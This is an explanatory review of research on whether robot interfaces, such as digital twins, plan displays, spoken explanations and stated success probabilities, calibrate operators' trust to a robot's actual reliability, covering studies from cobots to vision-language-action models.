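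The labels in this experiment record which of two motions a person preferred. Campagna and colleagues acknowledge that the labels don't show how much the person trusted either one. They also can't show whether the trust was justified, because the experiment varied how the arm moved, not how reliably it poured. Someone who trusted both motions too much could give the same answers as someone who trusted both too little.

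The accuracy figure probably overstates the model's performance too. To enlarge the dataset, Campagna and colleagues generated 630 artificial samples and labelled each by a majority vote of its five nearest real samples. They describe splitting the data into training and test sets after this step, so the test set probably included artificial samples, whose labels should be easier to predict than a real person's choice. They also describe no test on participants whose data was left out of training. A factory would need such a test to know how well the model works for a new operator.

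Single signals were hard to interpret. Across the group, looking less at the task usually went with preferring the new motion, but for one participant the opposite was true. Moving the head further also went with preferring the new motion, although some earlier research links such movement to discomfort. If a camera records an operator looking away, one can't tell whether they are confident or bored without knowing more about that person.

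Campagna and colleagues want robots to use such estimates to adapt their behaviour and foster trust. But a cobot could learn which speed and distance an operator finds reassuring, then keep to them while reaching for the wrong housing. The estimates would be more useful alongside the robot's chance of success. The interface could then alert an operator who looked away from a grasp that was likely to fail.

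### Designing a fair test

An experimenter has to vary a system's reliability to find out whether trust follows it. The usual method, according to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, is to vary how trustworthy the system is and measure how much people rely on it. A cobot experiment could use a clear camera image in some blocks of trials and a blurred one in others, while keeping the display the same. Changing the image during a session would also test what Lee and See call temporal specificity, or how closely trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability.

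The test must include faulty plans to show whether operators can tell good plans from bad ones. The faults should also vary, since people who expect a missing hammer on every trial will just look for that. The proportion of faulty plans is a compromise between realism and time. If 2% of plans fail in the factory, an experimenter would need 1,250 plans to include 25 faulty ones, which takes about three and a half hours at ten seconds each. Making a quarter of the plans faulty is much faster, but it may keep participants more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift.

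With a probabilistic program, a sensible plan can fail by chance and a reckless one can succeed, which makes an operator's decisions harder to score. In simulation, the experimenter can run each plan many times beforehand to estimate its chance of success, p. The invented example gives a penalty of 5 for a failed run and 1 for an unnecessary stop. The average penalty is then 5 × (1 − p) for letting a plan run and p for stopping it, since a stop is unnecessary only if the plan would have succeeded. The two are equal when p is 5/6, or about 0.83, so an operator should stop the housing grasp at its original 0.75 and let it run at 0.85, whatever happens on that occasion.

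Participants also need a stop button that works and enough time to use it. Choosing a favourite motion after the pour doesn't show whether someone would have stopped a bad one. If other duties would compete for an operator's attention at work, they should do so in the experiment too, and the experimenter has to record them because they also affect reliance.

Mistakes should have real consequences for participants. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to accept wrong advice when a correct answer is worth the effort of checking. Participants could lose five points of a cash bonus for a failed action and one for an unnecessary stop, the same penalties the experimenter uses for scoring. Asking them to imagine a damaged part is unlikely to have the same effect.

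Finally, the test should continue beyond the first session. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time, and that 20 of the 22 studies used novices. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* recommends studying repeated interaction and favouring behavioural evidence over reported attitudes. It also suggests a structured first session in which people experience the robot's limits before using it unsupervised. Researchers could compare operators with and without that introduction over several weeks, then reduce the camera's quality without warning and count how many bad plans each group accepts before adjusting.

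## Does seeing the plan bring trust into line with reliability?

A display that calibrates trust should affect trust in reliable and unreliable robots differently. A display that raises trust equally in both is only persuasive. Most experiments on this question report higher trust with a display or an explanation, but few varied how well the robot worked, so few can show whether trust became better calibrated or people were only persuaded.

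### Why a display might help or mislead

Suppose the housing cobot normally moves straight from the feeder to the fixture, but today it swings wide because its camera has detected a toolbox on the bench. An operator who can't see the toolbox may mistake the detour for a fault, stop the arm, and doubt it for the rest of the shift. If the display shows the toolbox and the path around it, the operator can see why the arm is taking a detour. Probabilistic programs cause more of these surprises than fixed routines do, so operators have more chances to lose trust needlessly.

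The same display can expose a bad plan, such as a grasp for housing A when housing B is in the feeder. The operator then rightly trusts that grasp less.

The case against transparency is that a display can reassure people without informing them. A smooth animation of an arm lifting a part looks competent whether or not the program has identified the part correctly. People who are impressed by the display may also check fewer plans. Suppose operators examine 90% of plans, chosen at random, and catch 80% of the bad ones they examine, or 72% of all bad plans. A new display helps them catch 90% of the bad plans they examine, but it seems so dependable that they now examine only 60% of plans. They then catch only 54% of all bad plans, even though each check is more effective.

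If the operators skipped checks only on plans that were almost certain to work, they would save time with little added risk. Checking less becomes dangerous if they skip checks on good and bad plans alike.

### XR-DT and its trust ratings

The largest reported rise in trust comes from XR-DT, the extended-reality digital twin that uses path integral control. It links a mobile robot, a Unity simulation and a headset. The headset shows the robot's planned path as a line and puts a box around the robot, green for the real world and yellow for the virtual one. The wearer can send the robot a command and see the path it plans in response.

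The headset also sends data to the planner, which uses it to predict where people will walk. In an early test with an existing prediction model, adding the direction of the wearer's head and gaze reduced the average error over four seconds from 0.25 to 0.17 metres.

XR-DT's developers handed out 60 questionnaires about people's experience of the system and received 53 valid responses. The ratings ran from 1 to 5.

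| Rating | Without XR-DT | With XR-DT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 2.41 | 4.51 | 2.10 |
| Trust | 2.20 | 4.75 | 2.55 |
| Safety | 2.87 | 3.54 | 0.67 |

If people gave whole-number ratings, an average of 4.75 means that at least three-quarters of the trust ratings were the maximum of 5. Belsare and colleagues' best display raised trust much less, even though their scale was longer.

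The description of the user study leaves out how the developers assigned people to the two versions, so each person may have rated both or only one. It also gives no order of presentation, spread of answers or significance test. Even so, a gap of 2.55 points with 53 responses is unlikely to be due to chance. Participants' expectations are a more serious worry, because anyone who rated both versions could easily guess which one the developers hoped would score higher.

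None of the questionnaire respondents rated a deliberately unreliable robot. In the navigation trials with real pedestrians, the robot had no collisions, whichever planner it used. If the respondents had seen similar performance, their trust rating of 2.20 without the display may have been too low, and some of the rise to 4.75 with it may have been justified. But a worse planner with an equally clear green line might have received the same rating. The developers argue that the display lets people anticipate and prevent unsafe movements, but they did not report testing whether anyone did.

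The navigation trials are better evidence because they recorded what people did. These are the averages with two pedestrians:

| Planner | Time pedestrians took | Closest distance to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard path integral control | 14.1 s | 0.44 m |
| XR-DT's planner, without the XR-DT interface | 11.7 s | 0.63 m |
| XR-DT's planner, with the interface | 11.1 s | 0.74 m |

People walked a little faster with the interface and stayed further from the robot. The developers suggest that seeing the robot's plan let people adapt to it, which is plausible. But most of the time saved came from the better planner, and the robot may also have behaved differently with the interface if it received better data about the pedestrians. Every trial went safely, so the results don't show whether people would have slowed down or stepped aside for a dangerous plan.

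### Explaining an unexpected detour

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an explanation prevents a loss of trust when a robot does something unexpected. The robot gave spoken explanations, and participants had no digital twin or view of its plan, so the results apply only indirectly to visual interfaces.

The 82 participants, mostly university students, carried out a virtual military mission on a computer. They followed a four-legged robot to a supply drop and, along the way, counted barrels that might be bombs. In training, they learned a route that crossed a river by a bridge. In the actual mission, the robot left this route before the river came into view. It said nothing to half of the participants and told the other half that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up.

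At the riverbed, an on-screen message revealed the outcome. Half of each group, or as close to half as possible, learned that the riverbed was dry and the team had arrived two minutes early. The rest learned that the riverbed hadn't fully dried, quicksand had blocked the way, and the mission had failed.

Kox and colleagues measured perceived trustworthiness on a 7-point scale four times during the mission. After the detour, it fell for the silent robot but stayed steady for the one that explained itself, leaving a gap of 1.2 points that narrowed to 0.8 by the end. By then, the outcome had a larger effect, with ratings 1.6 points higher after a success than after a failure. A failure reduced trust by about the same amount whether or not the robot had explained the detour. Final trust did not differ significantly between people whose robot had explained itself and failed and those whose robot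 had said nothing and succeeded.

This is good evidence that explaining a surprise can prevent an immediate loss of trust, but it does not show whether the stable trust was warranted. Participants heard the same explanation before successful and failed crossings, so it could not help them predict the outcome. The experimenters made the detour fail for 41 of the 82 participants, and for them the explanation was also wrong, because the river had not fully dried up.

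The participants may have been reasonable to keep trusting the robot, since a route with a 95% chance of being passable can be a sensible choice and still end in quicksand. But the robot gave no probability, and participants could not see the river to check its claim. A digital twin could have helped by showing a camera image of the riverbed or the robot's estimate of how firm it was. An operator who saw a wet patch would then have had a reason to object.

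The explanation may also have worked partly because the robot spoke. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that the silent robot lacked a voice as well as an explanation. They point out that spoken updates made no significant difference in training, when the robot followed the expected route. This makes it less likely that people simply preferred a talking robot, although a voice might reassure them more when they are unsure what is happening.

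Participants who received the explanation did not report a higher workload, and they counted barrels about as well as the others. Kox and colleagues note that transparency raised workload in some earlier studies, reduced it in others, and had no effect in the rest. They attribute the disagreement to the many meanings of transparency and the different settings of the studies. One short sentence of explanation, given at the moment of a surprise, adds little compared with a screen full of sensor readings.

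### How much should one outcome change trust?

Kox and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a robot's failures reduce trust more than its successes raise it. They relate this to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. But a stronger reaction to failure can also be reasonable. Suppose an operator thinks a robot's detours succeed either 90% of the time or 50% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. The operator then expects a 70% success rate. After one failure, the chance that this is the better robot becomes

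0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17

and the expected success rate falls to about 57%. After one success, the chance becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, and the expected rate rises to about 76%. The failure lowers the estimate by 13 percentage points, while the success raises it by only 6.

The right reaction to a failure also depends on what the operator knew beforehand. One fumble is little reason to doubt a cobot that gave the grasp a calibrated 75% chance of success. A failure after a stated 99% chance is much more informative because it suggests that the robot overestimated its chances. An interface that shows these chances could therefore help people avoid overreacting to ordinary bad luck and notice real faults sooner. Kox and colleagues' experiment did not test this, since the robot never reported its confidence.

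### Explaining a failure afterwards

Factory workers will also want to know why a cobot has just failed. Glawe, Kremer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Trust and Human Autonomy after Cobot Failures*, with 39 people in a virtual-reality warehouse. Participants pulled a lever to make a cobot fetch a package from a shelf. In the six main tasks, the cobot succeeded twice, its gripper failed twice, and it twice hit a second shelf and knocked it over. After one failure of each kind, a screen beside the cobot showed information about the failure and what to do next. The participants then climbed a staircase and fetched the package themselves.

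After each task, participants rated their trust and how well the work satisfied their need for autonomy, meaning acting by their own choice. Both scales ran from 1 to 6.

| What happened | Trust | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot succeeded | 4.04 | 4.34 |
| Gripper failed, no message | 2.79 | 3.51 |
| Gripper failed, message shown | 2.93 | 3.71 |
| Cobot knocked over a shelf, no message | 2.35 | 3.34 |
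| Cobot knocked over a shelf, message shown | 2.76 | 3.64 |

The message had a statistically significant effect on ratings of both trust and autonomy, but the effect was small compared with the drop caused by the failures. Averaged over the two kinds of failure, trust fell by 1.47 points without the message and by 1.20 with it, so the message offset about a fifth of the loss in trust. It offset about a quarter of the loss in autonomy. The more serious accident reduced trust further but had no significant extra effect on autonomy, perhaps because participants had to use the stairs either way.

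Glawe and colleagues describe the message as partially restoring trust. They took only one rating after each task, so they could compare trust after failures with and without a message, but not track how anyone's trust recovered. They also mention that some participants may not have read the message carefully, so the effect might be larger if everyone did.

Fully restoring trust may not have been desirable. The cobot failed in four of its six main tasks, so a person who noticed this had good reason to trust it less. An explanation justifies renewed trust if it gives a reason to expect fewer failures, for example because a technician has corrected the program. Without a repair, knowing the cause can still help someone trust the cobot more selectively. If only the gripper is faulty, the operator can let the arm move to the shelf but check the grasp. The questionnaire measured trust in the cobot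 as a whole, so it would not have detected this improvement.

The cobot's record influenced trust more than the message did. Before the virtual tasks, participants looked at a picture of the cobot and rated their trust at 3.91 on average. After all the tasks, the average was 2.96. Few of them had worked with a cobot before, so they had only the picture and their general expectations to go on for the first rating. The experimenters told everyone to use the cobot in every main task, so participants who had lost trust could not choose to work without it, and the experiment did not measure reliance.

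### When the display reveals a perception error

An older study with a real robot arm comes closest to the experiment this question needs. In *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021) asked 16 people to hand an 8-centimetre cube to the arm. A headset drew a wireframe where the robot estimated the cube to be and a semi-transparent gripper where the robot planned to grasp it. In half of the conditions, the researchers shifted the robot's estimate of the cube's position by about 10 centimetres and rotated the estimated cube by about 10 degrees. Participants wore the headset throughout, but it showed the graphics in only half of the conditions.

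Everyone had to complete three successful handovers in each of the four conditions, which makes 48 per condition. Newbury and colleagues counted the failed attempts along the way:

| Robot's estimate of the cube's position | Failures without graphics | Failures with graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 |
| With added error | 10 | 4 |

With the added error and no graphics, 10 of 58 attempts (17%) failed. With the graphics, 4 of 52 (8%) failed, the same rate as when the robot's estimate was accurate. Participants could see where the gripper would close and moved the cube there. Without the graphics, they kept adjusting their hands as the arm approached. The graphics let people compensate for the error without improving the robot's perception.

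Participants' average agreement with the statement that they trusted the robot "to do the right thing at the right time" was 3.94 out of 5 with the graphics and 3.06 without, a statistically significant difference. The added error lowered the average from 3.69 to 3.31, but this difference was not significant. The interaction was not significant either, so there was no clear sign that the graphics affected trust differently when the robot was wrong.

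The result can support either answer. When the robot made large errors, the display made handovers more reliable, so higher trust in the person and robot as a team was reasonable. With normal estimates, the display did not change the number of failures, yet there is no good evidence that it raised trust less than it did with large errors. The trust question also asked about the robot rather than the team, and the robot was wrong when it reached for a point 10 centimetres from the cube.

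Sixteen people is too few to settle the matter. The condition with the error always came after the one without it, so participants had more practice by then. They also could not refuse to hand over the cube, so Newbury and colleagues measured failures and opinions but not reliance.

The choice of items in a trust questionnaire can also favour a display. In *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality* (2022), users rated a robot with a system combining augmented reality and gaze tracking as more predictable, informative and communicative than the baseline, and better at providing feedback. These items came from a trust survey, but three of the four largely describe the display. A robot that displays a lot of information can score well on "informative" even if it often fails at its task.

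### Following a robot that may be wrong

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire in the best-known experiment on overtrust in robots, reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. A robot guided each of the 26 participants in the main experiment to a meeting room, and did so badly for half of them. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

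Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that a hidden researcher controlled the robot, whose bad guidance included entering the wrong room and driving in circles. The institute counts 42 volunteers across all versions of the test. Some people followed the robot after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Participants questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

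These results come from small groups. Thirteen out of 13 people followed a robot they had seen perform badly, but a true rate of about 80% could also produce that result. The setting also matters, because the robot was lit up and labelled as an emergency guide, smoke filled the familiar route, and participants had to decide quickly. According to the institute, people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. These conditions also differ from those of a cobot operator who has a stop button and ten seconds to think.

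*Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* in The Christian Science Monitor quotes Robinette and colleagues' conclusion that robots in dangerous situations must work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". This supports transparency, but their experiment also shows how difficult it is to get right. Even after an experimenter plainly announced that the robot had broken down, some people followed it a few minutes later. A warning is more likely to work if it appears during the decision it should affect. For the housing cobot, a doubtful grasp should therefore come with its own warning, even if the operator saw a general notice about the camera at the start of the shift.

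A newer experiment separated what people understood about a robot from what they decided to do. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people online videos of a household healthcare robot. The robot told a fictional user to take medication at 4 p.m., but the user remembered the time as 5 p.m. In the low-transparency version, the robot only repeated the time, while in the high-transparency version it gave details from its records, including that the schedule had been changed from an iPad through the family's shared account.

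| What participants chose or thought | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Would follow the robot, of those who chose 4 or 5 p.m. | 73% | 63% |
| Most likely cause was the user's own mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Most likely cause was someone else's change | 5% | 35% |

The records greatly changed how people explained the disagreement. They had no significant effect on the decision, although people relied on the robot slightly less when they had the records. Overall, 68% of those who chose one of the two times chose the robot's.

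Wang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards overtrust. That may be right, since some people followed the robot even though they suspected a fault or interference. But the video never established the correct time. If a partner had properly updated the schedule, it would be more accurate than the user's memory, and following the robot would be sensible. The participants also faced no risk from the medication. A firmer conclusion is that a display can improve people's account of what happened without much changing their reliance on the robot. Testing only whether participants understood the robot's information would have missed this.

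A robot's manner can influence trust too. *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025) describes an experiment that varied a robot's competence and attentiveness separately. Participants noticed the difference in competence, rating the more competent robot 7.0 on average and the less competent one 5.5. Yet three-quarters of the people with an attentive but less competent robot described a strong sense of collaboration. In Wang and colleagues' videos, by contrast, a friendlier robot that greeted the user and showed empathy did not significantly change whom people believed. Together, these results suggest that warmth may affect how people feel about a robot more readily than it affects a specific decision. An interface that responds attentively could gain an operator's goodwill in the same way without giving any better information about the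 next grasp.

### The missing experiment

A limited search found no experiment that varies both a cobot's reliability and a digital-twin display and measures reliance. Newbury and colleagues varied the robot's accuracy and the display, but their participants had to hand over the cube regardless.

Participants did have the missing choice in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025). They sorted medicines for hospital patients while robots offered to deliver the medicines. For each delivery, a participant could let the robot go on its own, with a 75% chance of success, or steer it by remote control, which took time away from sorting. The experiment was about repairing trust after failures, not showing plans. But the same choice would work well for a cobot, because participants who distrusted it could take over by giving up time on their own task.

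An invented example shows why the robot's reliability has to vary as well. Suppose operators work with either a cobot whose plans succeed 95% of the time or one whose plans succeed 60%. The table gives the share of plans they let run.

| Invented result | No display | Display that calibrates | Display that only reassures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot that succeeds 95% of the time | 80% | 92% | 92% |
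| Cobot that succeeds 60% of the time | 70% | 45% | 82% |

Both displays raise reliance on the reliable cobot by 12 percentage points, so an experimenter who tested only that cobot would see no difference between them and might recommend the one that only reassures. With the unreliable cobot, one display reduces reliance by 25 points and the other raises it by 12. XR-DT's questionnaires resemble the top row, but with ratings instead of decisions.

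Such an experiment would need more participants than most of those described so far. Detecting calibration requires comparing the display's effect on trust in one cobot with its effect on trust in the other. With equal groups, the difference between the two effects is twice as uncertain as their average, so detecting a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. If 40 participants were enough to show that a display raises trust overall, it would take about 160 to show that it raises trust in the more reliable cobot by that much more than in the other.

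## When does the display give a false picture of the robot?

When Newbury and colleagues' headset drew a cube in the wrong place, people could compare the wireframe with the cube in their hand and allow for the difference. An operator has a harder time when the display is wrong about the robot itself, or about what will happen when it moves. There are at least four ways for this to happen:

- The twin lags behind the world. A worker nudges the feeder tray 3 centimetres just after the camera takes its picture. Until the next picture arrives, the display shows the gripper closing neatly on a part that is no longer there.
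- The twin's geometry or physics is wrong. A technician fits gripper fingers that are 12 millimetres longer, and nobody updates the model. The animated arm clears the fixture by 8 millimetres, but the real fingers hit it. Similarly, an oily housing can slip out of a grip that holds in simulation.
- The stated probabilities are not calibrated. The display gives each grasp a 90% chance of success, but only 70 in 100 succeed.
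- The displayed plan doesn't determine the action. The screen reads "pick up housing A", but the network chooses its movements in some other way, and the arm reaches for housing B.

Each failure needs its own check. To reveal lag, the interface can show the age of its data. The acceptable age is roughly the position error the gripper can tolerate divided by the speed of the part. With a tolerance of 1 centimetre and a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second, the data must be less than a tenth of a second old. Comparing simulated motions with real ones reveals wrong geometry or friction, and comparing stated probabilities with recorded outcomes reveals poor calibration. An interface could pass all of these checks and still show one housing as the target while the arm picks up the other.

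### Why a long preview of a learned policy is a forecast

A conventional planner computes the arm's whole path before the arm moves, so the interface can draw the motion the arm will make unless the program replans. Many learned policies never compute such a path. The vision-language-action model (VLA), a prominent recent kind, is a large neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a VLA called DeepThinkVLA, which produces ten steps at a time. Each step has seven numbers: three for moving the gripper, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing it.

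At 20 steps per second, ten steps would last half a second. The policy then takes new images and chooses ten more. The commands for the fifth second don't exist yet, so the interface can't draw them. To preview ten seconds, the interface needs another model to predict what the cameras will see after the first ten steps. It then has to feed those predicted images to the policy and repeat the process about 20 times. If each round has an independent 2% chance of a serious error, the preview has about a one in three chance of containing at least one.

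World action models build the forecast into the policy by predicting future images along with the actions. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) examines two designs. In one, the network produces the images and actions together, while in the other it predicts the images first and then infers the actions that would produce them. The images in the second design help to choose the action, but they can still show its result incorrectly.

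*Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) describes a way to check whether the predicted images match the proposed action. A separate model infers the arm's motion from the images, and the software compares that motion with the proposed commands. This would catch images that show the arm moving left when the command is to move right, but it wouldn't show whether the part will end up in the gripper.

Ruan and colleagues instead compared the predicted images with those the simulated camera recorded after the robot had acted. Their consistency score is exp(−0.1 × d), where d is the mean squared difference between the two images in the network's compressed representation, so a perfect match scores 1. Successful runs tended to score higher than failed ones. In a pair with one of each, the successful run would score higher about 77% of the time for one model and 88% for the other. These figures overstate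 how well the score separates successes from failures, because they cover only the tasks in which successes scored higher on average.

In some of the other tasks, such as turning on a tap, failed runs scored higher than successful ones. The arm had often stalled, and the network easily predicted the nearly still scene. A cobot jammed against a fixture could likewise score almost perfectly by predicting that nothing will happen. An interface that reports the accuracy of recent predictions should therefore also report whether the robot is making progress.

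*GreenWAM* (2026) reports both useful and misleading forecasts. In successful runs under familiar conditions, the predicted images had about a ninth of the squared error of a forecast that repeats the last camera image. In one failed run under the same conditions, the network correctly predicted that the blocks would end up in the wrong order, so an operator watching the preview could have prevented the mistake. In a failed run under randomised conditions, where an operator would have needed the preview most, the predicted scene drifted away from the real one.

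### When the robot's stated reasoning doesn't match its actions

Some VLAs write out their reasoning before they act, but showing this text on the operator's screen could mislead the operator. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. In 200 driving scenes, they found that further training often improved a model's planned trajectory even when its written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

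They also argue that the text must agree with the action to be faithful, but that agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, since a policy could choose the action some other way and produce text that happens to fit. A better test is to change the stated reason. If a car changes lanes because of a fallen tree, removing the tree from the image should keep it in its lane. If a cobot's display gives a toolbox as the reason for a detour, someone could take the toolbox off the bench and see whether the arm still takes the detour.

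Sometimes the mismatch is obvious. In one example from *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the text correctly named the soup as the next object, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans were always right, and most failures came from actions that did not carry them out. To reduce these failures, the paper's method generates several action sequences, simulates each one, and has a vision-language model choose the one whose result best matches the text. This brings the robot's actions closer to the plan on the screen, but it relies on predicting the results correctly. If the simulator uses the wrong friction, the model could still choose a bad grasp.

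Karnik and colleagues measured the gap more directly in simulation. When DeepThinkVLA's text indicated a grasp or a release, the gripper's fingers moved as indicated in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they moved no more than 2 millimetres, which is ambiguous because the arm may still have been approaching the object or already holding it. The mismatch was clearer when the text indicated a release, as the fingers closed in 23.7% of those cases and opened in 8.7%.

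The team then replaced the text and ran the same 100 episodes with each version.

| Text given to the policy | Episodes completed (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86 |
| Corrected reasoning | 89 |
| Reasoning with the action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91 |
| Gibberish | 90 |
| No text | 91 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, though the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points. Still, if the text controlled the arm, telling it to release everything it should grasp would have caused far more failures. The text had some influence, since the gripper command differed from the original run in 19% to 27% of the altered segments. But the changes in the robot's actions didn't follow the changes in meaning. Karnik and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same model responded to the names of objects in its text,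 but not to spatial terms or the order of the steps.

The reasoning text matched the actions much better in Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model. In one scene, its text cited a green light for traffic going straight, although the car was turning left and faced a yellow arrow. Correcting the text made the predicted trajectory slow towards a stop. Steering the text towards correct statements also reduced collisions from 15.3% to 10.7% across 300 difficult simulated driving clips. With DeepThinkVLA, the same method made the text more accurate but left task success at about 78%. A designer therefore has to test each policy before displaying its reasoning as an explanation.

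Timing can also weaken the link between a robot's stated reasoning and its actions. *Fast ECoT* (2025) describes ways to speed up robots that reason in text, including one that generates the text asynchronously, so the text may no longer match the current action. The researchers measured faithfulness by making the model act after only part of its reasoning and comparing that action with the one it chose after all of it. The asynchronous version was generally less faithful, probably because of the time mismatch. An operator's screen could therefore show a reason for a movement that the arm has already finished.

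For a policy like DeepThinkVLA, the safest thing to draw is the short sequence of commands the software is about to send. The fingertip lines described earlier do this. They cover very little time, but if the arm is about to close on housing B, they will show it.

### How to test a displayed probability

A probability of success is easier to check than a reason, because one can see whether the grasp worked. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe the usual procedure:

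1. Record the stated probability and the outcome of each attempt.
2. Sort the attempts by stated probability and split them into groups of equal size.
3. Compare the average stated probability in each group with the share of attempts that succeeded.
4. Average the gaps, ignoring whether each is too high or too low. The result is the expected calibration error.

Here is an invented record of 400 grasps, with 100 in each group:

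| Average stated probability | Observed success | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is 0.27/4, or about 0.07. The program is overconfident in every group, though the first gap could easily be due to chance. Grasps in the last group fail twice as often as stated, 10% of the time instead of 5%, even though the gap looks small.

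A probability can have a low calibration error and still be of little use to the operator. If 75% of all grasps succeed, a program that always predicts 0.75 has a calibration error of zero, but it doesn't help the operator decide which grasps to check. A program that correctly predicts 0.95 for half of the grasps and 0.55 for the other half also has an error of zero, but it shows which grasps are more likely to fail. The Brier score distinguishes the two programs. It is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower is better. The first program scores 0.188 and the second 0.148.

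### What measurements on robot policies show

VLAs don't usually report a probability of success, so researchers have to estimate one. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities that the network assigned to its chosen commands, and tested this estimate on four VLAs in simulation, with 500 trials for each combination of model and task set. The average is only indirectly related to whether the whole task will succeed, because each probability applies only to the next command.

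The difference matters most late in a task. When Zollo and Zemel tracked the signal over time, its calibration improved until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still assign a high probability to its next movement, so the display would show high confidence when success was no longer possible. Averaging the probabilities over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the calibration error by up to about 40% for one model, but these tests used only the probability calculated before the robot moved.

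*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar signal had an average calibration error of 21 percentage points before the robot moved and 9 points midway through the task. The paper's alternative method, also called VLAConf, checks how closely the network's internal state resembles the states in successful demonstrations at the same stage. It then converts this resemblance into a probability using recorded successes and failures.

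For a policy called π0.5, VLAConf had an average calibration error of 0.062 in simulation. Predicting the overall success rate for every run gave a lower error of 0.017. But given a failed run and a successful one, VLAConf rated the failed run as riskier 88% of the time, while the constant prediction could do no better than chance. An operator would therefore learn far more from VLAConf, despite its larger calibration error.

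Huang and colleagues also tested VLAConf with changes to the objects, layout, lighting and cameras. The policy's success rate fell from about 91% to 67% in one set of changed tasks and 54% in another, while VLAConf's calibration error was only 0.020 and 0.043 respectively. These are good results, but Huang and colleagues first recalibrated VLAConf with labelled outcomes from each changed set. The results therefore show that the method can adapt once someone has collected new data, but not that a displayed probability would stay accurate immediately after a factory changed its lamps. Even after recalibration, there were signs of a few very overconfident failures when the lighting or the meaning of the instructions changed.

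The physical tests covered 151 runs with a real arm. The last column of this table gives the Brier score for predicting each task's observed success rate on every run.

| Task | Successes | Calibration error | VLAConf's Brier score | Constant prediction's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.053 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
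| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.158 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that VLAConf remains effective on the real robot, but the constant prediction scored slightly better on all three tasks. The comparison is a little unfair, because the constant uses success rates that nobody would know in advance. Even so, these runs provide little evidence that an operator could use VLAConf to tell which towel-folding attempt was about to fail.

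### Explaining a learned optimiser

*Human-AI Interaction in Industrial Robotics* (Alt, Zahn and colleagues, 2024) presents an interface for a tool that tunes the settings of ordinary industrial robot programs, such as the arm's speed. The tool trains neural networks on recorded runs to predict how the robot will move, what forces will occur and whether the task will succeed with given settings. It then searches for settings that give, for example, a faster cycle or a higher chance of success. The networks are opaque, but the robot still runs a program that an engineer can read. The networks' predictions can mislead the engineer, especially for settings that the recorded runs didn't cover.

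The interface has three stages. When choosing the training data, the user sees how widely each setting varied, a message about whether it varied enough, and the recorded paths in three dimensions, coloured by whether the run succeeded. After training, graphs compare the networks' predictions with runs kept out of the training data, and bars show how much each setting contributed to them. Finally, the user sees the old and new settings side by side. A simplified mode hides most of the technical controls.

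In the last stage, the user can also change a setting and watch the prediction change. An engineer who raises the speed should see the predicted impact force rise. If it falls, something is probably wrong with the model. This is a sensible check because engineers can use what they know about robots without having to understand neural networks. But it can only catch errors that look implausible, so a force that rises half as much as it should will probably go unnoticed.

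Twelve people familiar with robotics tried the system on a gearbox task, in which an arm searches for an axle and pushes a gear onto it. Four were also experts in AI, and the other eight were AI novices. Both groups rated their understanding of where the data came from at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Participants did not fully understand the bars, and the novices understood the predicted outputs less well than the experts did. The novices also reported feeling more rushed and more stressed or insecure.

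Alt and colleagues describe the study as preliminary. Every participant had the explanations, so the study can't show whether they helped. It also relied on people's ratings of their own understanding, which Wang and colleagues found to be a poor guide in their field-of-view experiment. A stronger test would have given some participants a badly trained network and counted how many noticed.

Alt and colleagues' planned follow-up would be an improvement. It would assign 120 people to four versions of the interface, with more or less explanation and more or less control, and record time taken, success rate, trust and workload. As described, the design doesn't vary how good the network is, so it could show whether explanations raise trust but not whether they make that trust better calibrated.

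### How ready are general-purpose models for industry?

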